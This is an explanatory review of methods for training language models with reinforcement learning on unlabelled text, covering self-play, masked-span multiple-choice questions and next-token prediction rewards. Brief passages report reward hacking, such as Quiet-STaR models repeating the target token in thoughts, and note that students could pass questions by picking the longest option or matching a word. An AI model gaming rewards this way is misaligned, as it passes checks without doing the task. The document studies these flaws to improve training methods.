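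In a controlled experiment with code, a misreading persisted despite an external check. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to interpret "at most n" as "less than n". In their self-play loop, the model wrote a specification and a program to carry it out, and the program's output became the reference answer. In the first round of one run, the reference answer contained the misreading on all 431 relevant tasks that they could check. After three rounds, no more than 3% of the model's samples were correct on test questions where the two readings differ. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs, the share of correct samples rose to between 23% and 58%.

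The interpreter ran every program correctly but could not detect when a program didn't match the specification. As a safeguard, a document has the same weakness, because the Challenger has to interpret it and may misread it.

Chauhan and colleagues also found that correct reference answers may not help. They planted a second misreading, in which "the k-th smallest" counts from zero. The copy without the planted error produced correct references for 395 of 428 tasks, but the model being trained almost never gave those answers. The loop kept only tasks with one to seven correct answers out of eight, so it discarded most of the corrective tasks. The misreading barely changed in one six-round run, though in another, training corrected it after a slow start. SPICE has a similar problem, since a document that contradicts an answer the Reasoner consistently gives will usually produce a pass rate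 of zero.

The SPICE paper doesn't report an audit of whether its reference answers are correct, and nobody else seems to have published one. The closest substitute is an analysis of question quality in *CasePlay*, which ran SPICE on medical case reports and selected questions that the Reasoner answered correctly exactly half the time, the rate SPICE treats as ideal. A grader scored these questions on whether they required combining clues, how much reasoning they needed, and how plausible the wrong options were, and 31.3% scored 0.6 or lower. Training on the questions above 0.6 raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 64.3%, while training on a random selection raised it to 63.5%.

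Scores on that rubric don't establish whether an answer is right. The grader was the Reasoner itself, which was given each question with the Challenger's answer and explanation, but not the case report. The analysis does show that a pass rate of 50% is a poor guide to quality. It also shows that SPICE's questions drew on only about a third of the source text before coverage levelled off, because the Challenger kept returning to the most obvious clues.

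*DARC* (2026) instead chooses the reference answer by vote. A copy of the model that can see the document answers the question several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference for a copy that can't. This should remove the Challenger's occasional errors, but not its consistent misreadings. In CasePlay's comparison, DARC beat SPICE by 1.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 0.9 on Qwen3-4B, and lost by 0.4 on OctoThinker-3B. DARC also trains on a fixed set of questions in order of difficulty, so the vote may not be responsible for the gains.

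### Searching for material and filtering the questions

SPICE's Challenger can only use the segment the program gives it. In KARL, which Databricks published in March 2026, the question writer searches a whole collection of documents and can combine what it finds. KARL also has a different aim, which is to train a search agent. The agent can look things up while it answers, so it doesn't need to remember the documents during training or testing.

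The question writer is the model being trained, initially GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model. For BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark about identifying a person or thing from several clues, it starts with ten documents and four example questions, searches for up to 60 steps, and proposes eight question-answer pairs. Providing the ten starting documents increased the questions' coverage of the document collection by 25%.

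The first round produced 13,882 pairs. Removing duplicates and pairs that resembled the benchmark's own questions left 8,358. The model then attempted each question eight times with the same search tool, and a filter dropped the questions it got right every time or not at all. GPT-4o-mini then reviewed the attempts and removed pairs that seemed ambiguous or wrong. This review removed both the Garth Brooks question and the Tesla question. Only 1,218 pairs, or 8.8% of the original total, were used for training.

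KARL's quality filter flagged 5.8% of the pairs it examined. If that figure is about right, most questions that pass a difficulty filter are sound, though it probably isn't a good estimate for SPICE. KARL's solver can search for evidence, so when the reference answer is wrong, the solver will often fail all eight attempts and the question will be removed before the quality filter is applied. The solver's evidence also helps GPT-4o-mini detect mistakes, whereas SPICE's Reasoner answers from memory. GPT-4o-mini may still miss some errors because it isn't given the source documents.

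The developers checked some of the flagged pairs by hand and found the decisions reasonable, but they didn't test whether removing flagged pairs improved the trained model. They skipped the filter for BrowseComp-Plus in the second round. The paper is inconsistent about whether the questions for the other training benchmark, which involves writing biomedical reports, went through a quality filter.

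After two rounds, the average score on six search benchmarks rose from 52.6 to 58.9. On the four benchmarks not used in training, it rose from 51.2 to 53.7. In the second round, many more of the improved model's own questions were too easy for it, which KARL cites as a reason for approaches like SPICE. KARL generates questions and discards most of them, while SPICE trains the question writer to hit the right difficulty, so a natural next experiment would be to combine SPICE's reward with KARL's quality filter.

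In SPICE, the model writes a question and a reference answer while it can see the document. The same model then answers the question without the document, and a rule checks its response against the reference. The document supplies facts for the question and sometimes the answer. The reward uses no human answers or stronger model, but people selected the corpora, and KARL also relies on example questions from its benchmarks and on GPT-4o-mini as a filter.

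## Golden Goose: turning web pages into multiple-choice questions

In SPICE, the Challenger has to work out the reference answer and can get it wrong. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, January 2026) instead removes part of a text and uses the missing words as the reference answer. A strong language model adds wrong alternatives, and the model being trained (the student) chooses from the list.

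### Making a question from a paragraph

GPT-5 reads a text, picks a run of consecutive steps that matter to its reasoning, and replaces them with a gap. It then writes wrong options that resemble the removed span in style and length:

question = (text with a gap, {removed span} ∪ {wrong options})

The options appear in random order, and a rule checks whether the student picked the removed span.

In the lighthouse passage, GPT-5 might remove the reason for the choice of stone:

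> The engineer Ruth Tarrant finished the Skerry Point lighthouse in 1871. She built it from basalt, ____. Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902, when the harbour board put in an electric one.

- A: because basalt was lighter to carry up the tower
- B: because the local sandstone crumbled in salt air
- C: because the harbour board owned a basalt quarry
- D: because electric lamps cracked the local sandstone

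The answer is B. A student can reject A if it knows that basalt is a heavy stone, and D because the electric lamp came 31 years later. But nothing in the passage rules out C, so even a careful student has to guess between B and C.

The method suits texts in which the missing part follows from the rest. In one example, Lu and colleagues remove a chemical equation from a textbook solution. The next equation uses hydroxide ions, so the missing one must produce them, and the student can work out which option does.

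The student also sees all the text around the gap, unlike in a closed-book test, so Golden Goose trains reasoning about a text more than memory of it. Lu and colleagues don't test whether the student remembers the source texts.

Golden Goose also tests having the student write the missing text itself, which would need a grader. A heavily trained model with 1.5 billion weights failed every attempt on more than 83% of the maths questions, largely because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap.

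### Cleaning web pages

Web pages contain menus, dates and half-finished arguments, so GPT-5 first has to "extract or summarize" a coherent passage of about 100 to 600 words, or return nothing if the page has no educational value. In one example, a forum page about file systems has a username and date in the middle of an explanation. The cleaned passage leaves them out, and the gap replaces the sentence about what an attacker could do.

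Some gaps were still easy to fill from the surrounding words. Lu and colleagues therefore had the student answer each web question 16 times and removed the questions it always got right. Unlike KARL's developers, they describe no filter for questions the student always gets wrong. The result was about 180,000 cybersecurity questions, mostly from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

The larger *Golden Goose* dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, comes from texts that already pair a question with a solution, although the paper's conference summary describes the method as a way to use "ordinary internet text". Nvidia's model card for *GooseReason-4B-Instruct* lists 235,836 maths questions from a problem-solving forum, 281,793 programming questions and 155,496 science questions from textbooks. The total of 673,125 is slightly below the "over 0.7 million" that Lu and colleagues report. A teacher model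 wrote the programming solutions, so a model supplied the correct option in 42% of the dataset. Only the cybersecurity questions start from unlabelled text.

### Compared with more training on the old data

Lu and colleagues wanted new questions for models that had stopped improving on existing ones. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had already been trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 RLVR tasks. Only about 25% of those tasks still produced both correct and incorrect rollouts, compared with about 70% of the new questions.

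Training the model for another 1,100 GPU-hours on the old tasks raised its average by 0.63 points in maths, 0.95 in programming and 0.13 in science. With the new questions added, the gains were 2.71, 2.12 and 3.48 points.

The larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct stopped improving much sooner, after about 300 steps. These are its percentages of correct answers, averaged over six maths benchmarks and six programming benchmarks, with GPQA for science:

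| Training | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| 333 steps on the old tasks | 71.7 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| Then 156 more steps on the old tasks | 70.4 | 53.9 | 62.9 |
| Or 270 more steps with new questions added | 73.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 |

The last two rows differ in the number of steps as well as the data. But adding the new questions also gave better results at the same number of steps in a separate 200-step run that started from the original model. Most of the benchmarks aren't multiple choice, so the gains don't come just from practice with the format.

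It is less clear that masked text beats other new material, because any fresh questions have an advantage over a set in which three-quarters of the tasks teach the model nothing. The best available comparison is with RLVE, which generates new puzzles from hand-built programs. With a similar amount of computing, RLVE was very effective in maths but gained only 0.62 points in science, where such programs are hard to write.

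The old tasks also stayed in the mix. According to the model card, they made up 55% of it for the 4-billion-weight model, so much of the reward still came from ordinary RLVR data.

In cybersecurity, 100 training steps on the web questions raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three benchmarks from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from CTI-MCQ, where the score rose by 10.4 points. The other two scores rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points. Lu and colleagues stress that their model beat a larger cybersecurity specialist model, which averaged 67.9%, but Qwen was already ahead of it before this training. Practice with the format may explain part of the gain, because all three benchmarks are multiple choice and there was no control run on multiple-choice questions about another subject.

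### Getting the right answer for the wrong reason

A student that guesses at random will sometimes pick the removed text. The last column below gives the probability that 16 random guesses include at least one right answer and one wrong one:

| Options | Chance score | Mixed results in 16 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | >99.9% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.0% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 81.5% |

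A student guessing at random among nine options would get mixed results on about 85% of the questions. The 70% figure for the new dataset is therefore weak evidence that the student learns anything from the questions. The benchmark gains are much better evidence.

Eliminating wrong options raises the odds of a correct guess further. If six of the eight wrong options are obviously wrong, a guess among the other three is right a third of the time. Lu and colleagues found that with only three options, most of the maths questions became too easy, because the student looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. They used nine options to make elimination harder.

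Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, examined how the wrong options affect training. They took exam questions with ten options and kept the correct answer and a single wrong one. To measure how tempting each wrong option was, they had a model answer every question eight times and counted how many of its wrong answers went to that option. They then trained two models on different versions of the questions and tested them with all ten options. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

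| Wrong options in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The least tempting one | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| A random one | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| The most tempting one | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| All nine | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Weak options hurt training badly. The models soon answered many of the training questions correctly every time, and their responses got shorter. But choosing the most tempting option instead of a random one improved results by less than a point. Avoiding options that the student can reject without reasoning seems to matter most.

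Training with all nine wrong options helps partly because the test also has ten options. When the test had only two, Llama did better after training with two options (80.3%) than with ten (77.0%). Models trained with two options also picked A and B too often when tested with ten.

But more options make the reward more accurate. The share of sampled responses that earned a reward despite faulty reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the responses, and people then verified them.

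An option meant to be wrong can also turn out to be correct. Guo and colleagues' generator sometimes wrote another name for the correct answer, such as "Thiamine" for "Vitamin B1". A separate check caught at least one such option in 4.4% of 5,000 medical questions. Lu and colleagues describe no such check. In their programming example, one of the "wrong" lines reserves more memory than necessary, but the program would still run.

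### Checking the span and mixing languages

When GPT-5 summarises a web page, the removed span may be GPT-5's wording instead of the author's. Park, Kim and colleagues address this in their October 2026 version, described in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*. They instruct OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to extract a passage and copy out a span, reproducing both exactly. A program then looks for the span in the passage and replaces it with the gap, or rejects the question if it finds no match. In a separate step, gpt-oss-120b writes the wrong options, so that each question has nine options in total.

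This guarantees that the correct option fits the gap, but not that the original author wrote it. The program compares the span with the extracted passage, which the model also wrote out, rather than with the source page. If the model paraphrased a sentence in both places, the check would pass. The program also accepts approximate matches when exact ones fail.

The method produced 207,048 cybersecurity questions and 158,714 medical ones. For each of the three students, Park and colleagues then removed the questions it got right eight times out of eight and those that drew its shortest responses, which left about 44,000 to 50,000 for training.

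The aim was to improve performance in languages with little specialised text. Park and colleagues translated the English questions and also made mixed versions, with some phrases of a passage in the other language or the passage in one language and the options in another. SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, then trained on different versions alongside a general set of reasoning tasks. These are its average scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks:

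| Training | Tested in Korean | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 61.1 |
| General tasks only | 50.2 | 64.9 |
| With English questions | 54.6 | 67.0 |
| With Korean questions | 58.5 | 67.8 |
| With separate English and Korean questions | 55.8 | 66.8 |
| With mixed-language questions as well | 61.5 | 68.3 |

Qwen2.5-3B's Korean average was 35.0% with general tasks only and 35.9% with the mixed questions, and this result held over three runs. The mixed questions also gave the best averages in Swahili, Hindi and Japanese. The benefit was smaller in medicine.

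The paper's examples show how a student could avoid the intended reasoning. One question is about SPF, a system for checking that an email comes from an authorised server. The correct option is about 80 words, and none of the other eight is much longer than 30, although the prompt specified similar lengths. One of the "wrong" options is also an accurate short description of SPF. Length is therefore a better guide to the expected answer than knowledge of SPF, and the reward would teach the student to prefer the longest option.

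In a medical example, the sentence after the gap begins "Drug-induced pneumonia may also arise", and only the correct option mentions pneumonia, so the student can answer by matching that word. Filtering out the easiest questions should remove some questions like this, but not those where the student uses the clue only some of the time.

### Self-improvement or help from a stronger model?

The student never imitates GPT-5's reasoning, and the correct options for the maths and science questions come mainly from people. But GPT-5 decides which steps are worth testing and which mistakes look plausible, and both decisions require understanding the text. Lu and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it was the strongest model available and did not compare it with a weaker one, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from the text and how much from GPT-5's choices.

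The closest evidence about a student building its own questions comes from Guo and colleagues. Starting from medical exam questions with four options, their method replaces weak wrong options over seven rounds, keeping a new option only if it tempts the student more than the old one. Either the student or a larger model can write the options. These are average scores on five medical benchmarks:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
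|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 39.4 |
| Original exam options | 49.5 | 40.9 |
| Options improved by Qwen2.5-32B | 51.9 | 42.6 |
| Options improved by the student | 52.5 | 42.4 |

The students did about as well with wrong options they wrote themselves as with those from a much larger model. Guo and colleagues suggest that a student's own mistakes are closer to what it finds confusing. GPT-5 therefore seems less essential for writing wrong options than one might expect.

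The gain over the original options is small enough that repeat runs matter. Guo and colleagues report three, but their averages for training on the original options, 48.6% and 39.3%, nearly match those of the untrained models in the main results. The repeat runs may therefore have used the wrong baseline.

These students also started with questions and correct answers from human exams. A small model could find it much harder to pick a passage worth testing and choose a span that the rest of the text determines than to invent a tempting wrong answer. None of the three papers has the student do all of this. A direct test would be to run Golden Goose twice on the same web pages, once with GPT-5 building the questions and once with the student building them.

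In Golden Goose, GPT-5 makes each question by choosing a span of text as the correct answer and writing the wrong options. In the cross-lingual version, gpt-oss-120b does this. The reference answer and its surrounding context come from the source text, except where a model has summarised the page or written the solution. A rule checks the student's choice. The maths and science questions still rely on human-written solutions, and existing RLVR tasks made up more than half of the main training mix.

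## Rewarding predictions of what the text says next

Golden Goose needs a strong model to choose which words to remove from a text and to write the wrong answer options. If the student predicts the missing words instead, nobody has to write anything, because the opening of a document serves as the question and the words that follow as the reference answer.

Ordinary pretraining treats the next token in the text as the right answer. In 2025, groups at Microsoft, Tencent and Nvidia each added a step in which the model reasons before it predicts, and used reinforcement learning to favour reasoning that leads to good predictions. Unlike a majority vote among the model's own answers, this reward depends on the actual text, so the model can't get it just by answering consistently.

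### Predicting a token

Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research released Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT, in June 2025. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what might follow, and puts its prediction in a box. A program compares the prediction with the text, character by character:

reward = 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops where a token ends, otherwise 0

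After "She built it from", the prediction "basalt" earns 1, and so does "basalt, because the local sandstone". "Granite" and "volcanic rock" earn 0. Without the rule about token endings, a model could write just "b" and earn 1 whether the next word was basalt, brick or bluestone. Dong and colleagues also tried checking only the first token, and giving wrong tokens partial credit according to their probability. These versions did about as well.

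Many tokens can be predicted without reasoning, such as the "of" in "a great deal of". A small model therefore first predicts the next token at every position, and a program drops the positions where the small model is confident. For each remaining position, the main model writes eight rollouts and trains on them with GRPO.

Dong and colleagues present RPT as a way to use web text for reinforcement learning, but their corpus was OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions. Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could also already reason at length. They list both as limitations. These are the percentages of tokens predicted correctly in OmniMATH text that they held back from training, at three levels of difficulty:

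| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, before RPT | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Reasoning first, before RPT | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first, after RPT | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% must come from learning what the task is, since the same model could already predict 41.6% of the tokens without reasoning. Reasoning accounts for the remaining three or four points, and it takes a lot of compute because the model may write up to 8,192 tokens to predict one.

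RPT also improved the model's performance on tasks other than predicting text. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on the graduate-level SuperGPQA. On 200 questions with checkable answers, RPT raised the score from 51.2% to 56.3%. After both models were trained further with RLVR, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the original model 52.7%.

For comparison, Dong and colleagues trained the original model on the same corpus by ordinary next-token prediction. Its score on the 200 questions fell sharply to 10.7%, and RLVR then raised it only to 13.0%. The short written solutions had probably trained the model out of reasoning at length, so the comparison is a poor guide to how RPT would do against well-run pretraining. Dong and colleagues also don't report matching compute between the two methods.

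### Predicting a sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, have the model predict a whole sentence. Their method, RLPT, came from Tencent in September 2025 and alternates between two tasks. In one, the model sees the text so far and predicts the next sentence. In the other, it also sees the sentence after the missing one and fills the gap between them. Training maximises

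average reward for next sentences + λ × average reward for missing middle sentences

where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Exact matching wouldn't work for whole sentences, so Li and colleagues used a grader from the start and told it to compare meanings. This was still too strict, because sentences carry very different amounts of information. In a worked solution, one sentence might contain a single formula and the next might solve a whole subproblem. The model often predicted the content of several sentences at once, and the grader marked this as wrong because it didn't match the next sentence alone.

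They fixed this by showing the grader several of the sentences that follow:

reward = 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the opening part of those sentences, otherwise 0

Suppose the model has read only the first sentence of the lighthouse passage and predicts that Tarrant chose basalt because sandstone crumbled in the sea air, and that the lamp burned whale oil until 1902. The strict grader would reject this prediction because it continues into the third sentence, but the new grader would accept it. With the new reward, the model wrote longer responses and improved more on maths problems.

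The grader only has to recognise a paraphrase, much like GPT-4.1 in SEAL's experiments. Li and colleagues call the grader a generative reward model and don't say how strong it is compared with the models they trained.

Their corpus is closer to ordinary text than OmniMATH. It includes Wikipedia, arXiv papers and online conversations, which a language model helped to filter for quality. But they added curated question-answer data for maths, and before any reinforcement learning they finetuned each model on examples of following instructions. These are the percentages of correct answers after that finetuning and after RLPT:

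| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 → 59.4 | 34.7 → 36.2 | 16.7 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 → 80.8 | 59.7 → 64.8 | 31.3 → 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 → 83.0 | 64.9 → 68.3 | 45.5 → 47.5 |

The biggest gain, Llama's on GPQA-Diamond, is the least informative. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Llama started well below that and ended just above it, so it may only have learned to give answers in the expected form.

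On the AIME 2024 maths test, RLPT raised Qwen3-4B's score from 20.6% to 27.2%. RLVR from the same starting point reached 27.6%, and RLPT followed by RLVR reached 29.9%. Nearly matching RLVR without checking any final answers is impressive, although the text the model predicted included the curated maths data. Li and colleagues don't compare RLPT with ordinary training on the same text, or with any other use of the same compute, so their results don't show that rewarding predictions was a better way to use the corpus.

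### Measuring how much a thought helps

Under RPT and RLPT, a thought that makes the right continuation somewhat more likely earns nothing if the final prediction is still wrong. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give credit for partial help. In their method, which Nvidia released in October 2025, the model writes a thought and then assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The reward compares this with the probability without a thought:

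reward = log P(next token | text so far, thought) − log P₀(next token | text so far)

P₀ comes from a copy of the model that changes slowly and never writes thoughts. After each training step, the copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the current model.

Suppose the copy gives "basalt" a probability of 0.2 after "She built it from". If the model writes a thought that soft stone wears away quickly by the sea, the probability rises to 0.5 and the reward is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If it instead writes that lighthouses are usually granite, the probability falls to 0.05 and the reward is log(0.05/0.2), or −1.39. The reward is calculated from these probabilities, so the model doesn't need to produce an answer that can be extracted and checked.

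The model writes G thoughts about the same token, usually 16, and training compares them:

advantage = G/(G − 1) × (reward − mean reward)

With four thoughts, the numbers might be:

| Probability of "basalt" after the thought | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.92 | +1.61 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.39 |
| 0.1 | −0.69 | −0.54 |
| 0.05 | −1.39 | −1.46 |

The thought that makes no difference gets a positive advantage because the average thought made the prediction worse. Even if every thought makes it worse, training will reinforce the least harmful one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this with an example in which the rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. One update moves probability towards the better thoughts and raises the expected reward from −0.550 to −0.528. The model would do better still by not thinking about such a token, but the method doesn't allow that.

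The comparison with P₀ is the most distinctive part of the reward, but it has no effect on training in the published algorithm. All the thoughts about a token share the same P₀, so log P₀ cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean. If P₀ were 0.02 instead of 0.2, every reward in the table would rise by 2.30 and every advantage would stay the same. RLP therefore trains only on the log-probability of the true token after the thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues present the slow copy as a safeguard against reward hacking. When they tested four speeds of updating it, the overall scores ranged only from 38.8 to 39.5, which could be chance variation between runs.

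Dong and colleagues warn that models exploited Quiet-STaR, an earlier system that rewarded helpful thoughts, by repeating the target token in the thought. In RLP the model writes the thought before it sees the token, so naming a token is risky. Suppose the next token is "basalt", which has a probability of 0.2 without the thought. A thought that names "basalt" raises the probability to 0.9, for a reward of +1.50, and one that names another stone cuts it to 0.02, for a reward of −2.30. If the model guesses "basalt" one time in five, its average reward is −1.54. To earn a positive reward on average, a thought has to draw on the text or the model's knowledge.

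### What RLP was compared with

Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe a reward at every position in a document, but in their experiments they use only one random token per document. In each run of 200 steps, with 512 documents per step, the model processes 170 million tokens and receives rewards on about 102,000 of them.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with RLP on a billion tokens of academic papers, maths textbooks and web pages. A second copy trained on the same tokens by ordinary next-token prediction. Both then went through the same supervised finetuning and RLVR. The published maths averages need correcting, because they divide the sum of five benchmark scores by six. These averages use the individual scores:

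| Training | Maths | Science | Maths after finetuning and RLVR | Science after finetuning and RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Next-token prediction | 36.9 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| RLP | 38.1 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |

In maths, ordinary training on the same text achieved most of RLP's gain. RLP's lead was larger in science, partly because ordinary training lowered the model's MMLU score from 50.1% to 42.0%. The headline figure of 19% is the relative improvement over the untrained model, or about six points, in an overall average that counts science twice.

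Generating sixteen thoughts per token takes far more compute than reading the text once, so a comparison on equal tokens favours RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at roughly equal compute, using 170 million tokens of Nemotron-CrossThink for RLP and 6 billion for ordinary training. The untrained model averaged 34.2, ordinary training 38.0 and RLP 43.4. (In their appendix, they wrongly list the 38.0 as 35.6, which makes the lead look larger.) They counted each token that RLP generates as if the model had trained on it, although generating a token takes about a third of the compute, so the baseline got more than its share.

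This is the best evidence that any of the three methods beats ordinary training, but the baseline may have been weak. Its learning rate never exceeded one millionth, while Li and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher in their supervised finetuning. The comparison also doesn't test raw text, because Nemotron-CrossThink is a collection of questions and answers with reasoning.

Other runs come closer to doing so. RLP averaged 41.7 with 170 million tokens of academic papers, 41.6 with maths textbooks, and 42.1 with a corpus called Web-Crawl. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe Web-Crawl in one place as general text without reasoning and in another as question-answer pairs from web pages, so the papers and textbooks are better evidence that RLP works on ordinary documents, though these runs had no baseline with equal compute.

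The largest gain was for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an Nvidia model. The developers took a version that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP to another 250 million. The resulting model averaged 61.3 overall and scored 78.8% on MMLU. A version that had continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion tokens averaged 42.8 and scored 54.1% on MMLU. A model already trained on nearly 20 trillion tokens can't have gained that much knowledge from so little text, so RLP must mostly have helped it use or express what it had already learned.

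After the same finetuning and RLVR, the version with RLP scored 68.1 and the version without it scored 65.3. RLP's lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to 2.8, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that its gains "compound" with later training. When the models sampled their answers to the science questions instead of always choosing the most probable token, the version without RLP scored higher, at 66.9 compared with 64.8.

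They also ran RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With the same number of rewarded tokens, RPT averaged 35.7 and RLP averaged 42.9. RPT's developers had used a much larger model that could already reason, so the result mainly suggests that RLP is the better choice for a small base model.

### Likelihood rewards that need an answer key

RLP's reward has close relatives that apply to questions and answers instead of running text. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced VeriFree, in which the model reasons about a question and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer:

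reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose the reference answer is "basalt" and, after some line of reasoning, the model would give that answer 30% of the time. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 on 30% of samples and 0 on the rest. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which has the same average but doesn't depend on which answer the model samples. VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, with a weight equal to the reward. If the reasoning ends with seven apples and the right answer is six, the weight is small, so this does little to teach the model to write "six" after reasoning that points to seven.

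Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the answer's tokens and subtract the average without reasoning:

reward = mean P(answer token | question, reasoning) − mean P(answer token | question)

with negative values set to 0. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can ruin it. Yu and colleagues compare the token probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ by a factor of five, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55.

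For a one-token answer, the rewards treat the two thoughts about basalt like this:

| Reward | Probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | Probability falls from 0.2 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| RPT (average over samples) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| RLP | 0.92 | −1.39 |
| VeriFree | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| RLPR | 0.30 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of a small verifier model. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. The two methods were within half a point of each other on smaller models. Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree on Qwen2.5-7B, where it averaged 49.4 on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for RLVR with a rule and 53.6 for RLPR.

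VeriFree and RLPR both remove the checker but still need reference answers. VeriFree used about 61,000 question-answer pairs, all with answers shorter than seven tokens, and RLPR used 77,000. A larger model also helped filter each set. RLP doesn't need reference answers because it uses the next token in the text instead, but predicting the next token is often much less meaningful than predicting an answer.

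### Only one continuation counts

In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to all these attempts to get a reward from running text. A maths problem has a definite answer, but a text could continue in many reasonable ways, and its author wrote only one. A model might reason well and predict that Tarrant chose granite for its strength, but its reasoning would get a low reward because the text says basalt. Tan and colleagues conclude that a single fixed continuation can't provide rigorous verification, though they accept that such training can be a useful warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

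They make this argument in an appendix, without an experiment comparing their method with RPT, RLPT or RLP. Their method doesn't help with unlabelled text either, because it scores answers to 7,500 maths problems against known solutions. It then hides the question while updating the weights.

Defenders of RLP can fairly reply that its reward doesn't assume only one continuation is reasonable. Suppose that in similar documents the stone is granite 60% of the time and basalt 40%. The logarithmic reward is highest on average when the thought leads the model to give granite a probability of 0.6 and basalt 0.4. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove more generally that the expected reward equals the reduction in average prediction loss. Each continuation is a noisy sample of what authors write, and the noise averages out over many documents.

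The reply works less well for RPT. A model that always predicts granite earns 0.6 on average, while one that predicts each stone as often as it occurs earns 0.52, so training on this reward favours always predicting the most common continuation. The problem is larger for RLPT, because there are a huge number of reasonable next sentences and the grader accepts only what the author wrote next.

Zhou and colleagues trained one model with a single reference answer per maths problem and another with several equivalent forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6. The extra forms helped only slightly. Because these forms all express the same answer, the result doesn't show that a single reference is enough when the alternatives are different claims, such as granite and basalt.

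None of this shows that the reasoning behind a good prediction is sound. Reasoning that leads to "basalt" from a false belief about whale oil gets the same reward as reasoning that leads to it from the properties of stone. RLVR has this weakness too. Running text adds another problem, because the model may have memorised the document in pretraining and can recite the next words without reasoning. Li and colleagues' corpus includes Wikipedia and arXiv, which most language models were trained on. Using news about events after the model's training data ends would avoid this problem.

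### Predicting a fact and knowing it

RPT, RLPT and RLP don't include a closed-book test on their training documents, as SEAL does, so their benchmark gains don't show whether the models learned any of the content of those documents.

These rewards do little to teach a model new facts, because a new fact is hard to predict from the text before it. RLPT can only reward what a well-informed reader could have inferred. If the model has read only the first sentence about Skerry Point, none of its eight predictions is likely to include the facts that the stone was basalt and that sandstone crumbled in salt air. RLPT then gives every prediction 0, and the model learns nothing from that sentence. Showing the model the following sentence as well doesn't help, because that sentence is about the lamp.

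RPT has a better chance because the model has to predict only one token. If it predicts "basalt" 2% of the time, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of eight rollouts gets it right. Training would then make the model more likely to predict "basalt" at that point in the passage. As with ordinary training, it might not make the model more likely to give "basalt" as the answer to a question.

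RLP always gives some signal, since every thought changes the probability of the next token at least slightly. But it trains the model only on the tokens of the thought and omits the ordinary next-token loss, so it never trains the model directly to write "basalt". It also rewards the prediction of only one token in the document, and that token is unlikely to be "basalt".

An example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggests what the model learns instead. A news story about a school competition to design Christmas ornaments breaks off after "The four winning classes will". In its thought, the model predicts that the next sentence will add a detail, such as what the classes receive, in the same neutral tone. This is a sensible expectation for a news story and would help predict the next token, but it adds no information about the competition. RLP also lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia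 text from 5.8 to 4.5. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute this drop to the thoughts, so it is evidence of better prediction and not of stored facts.

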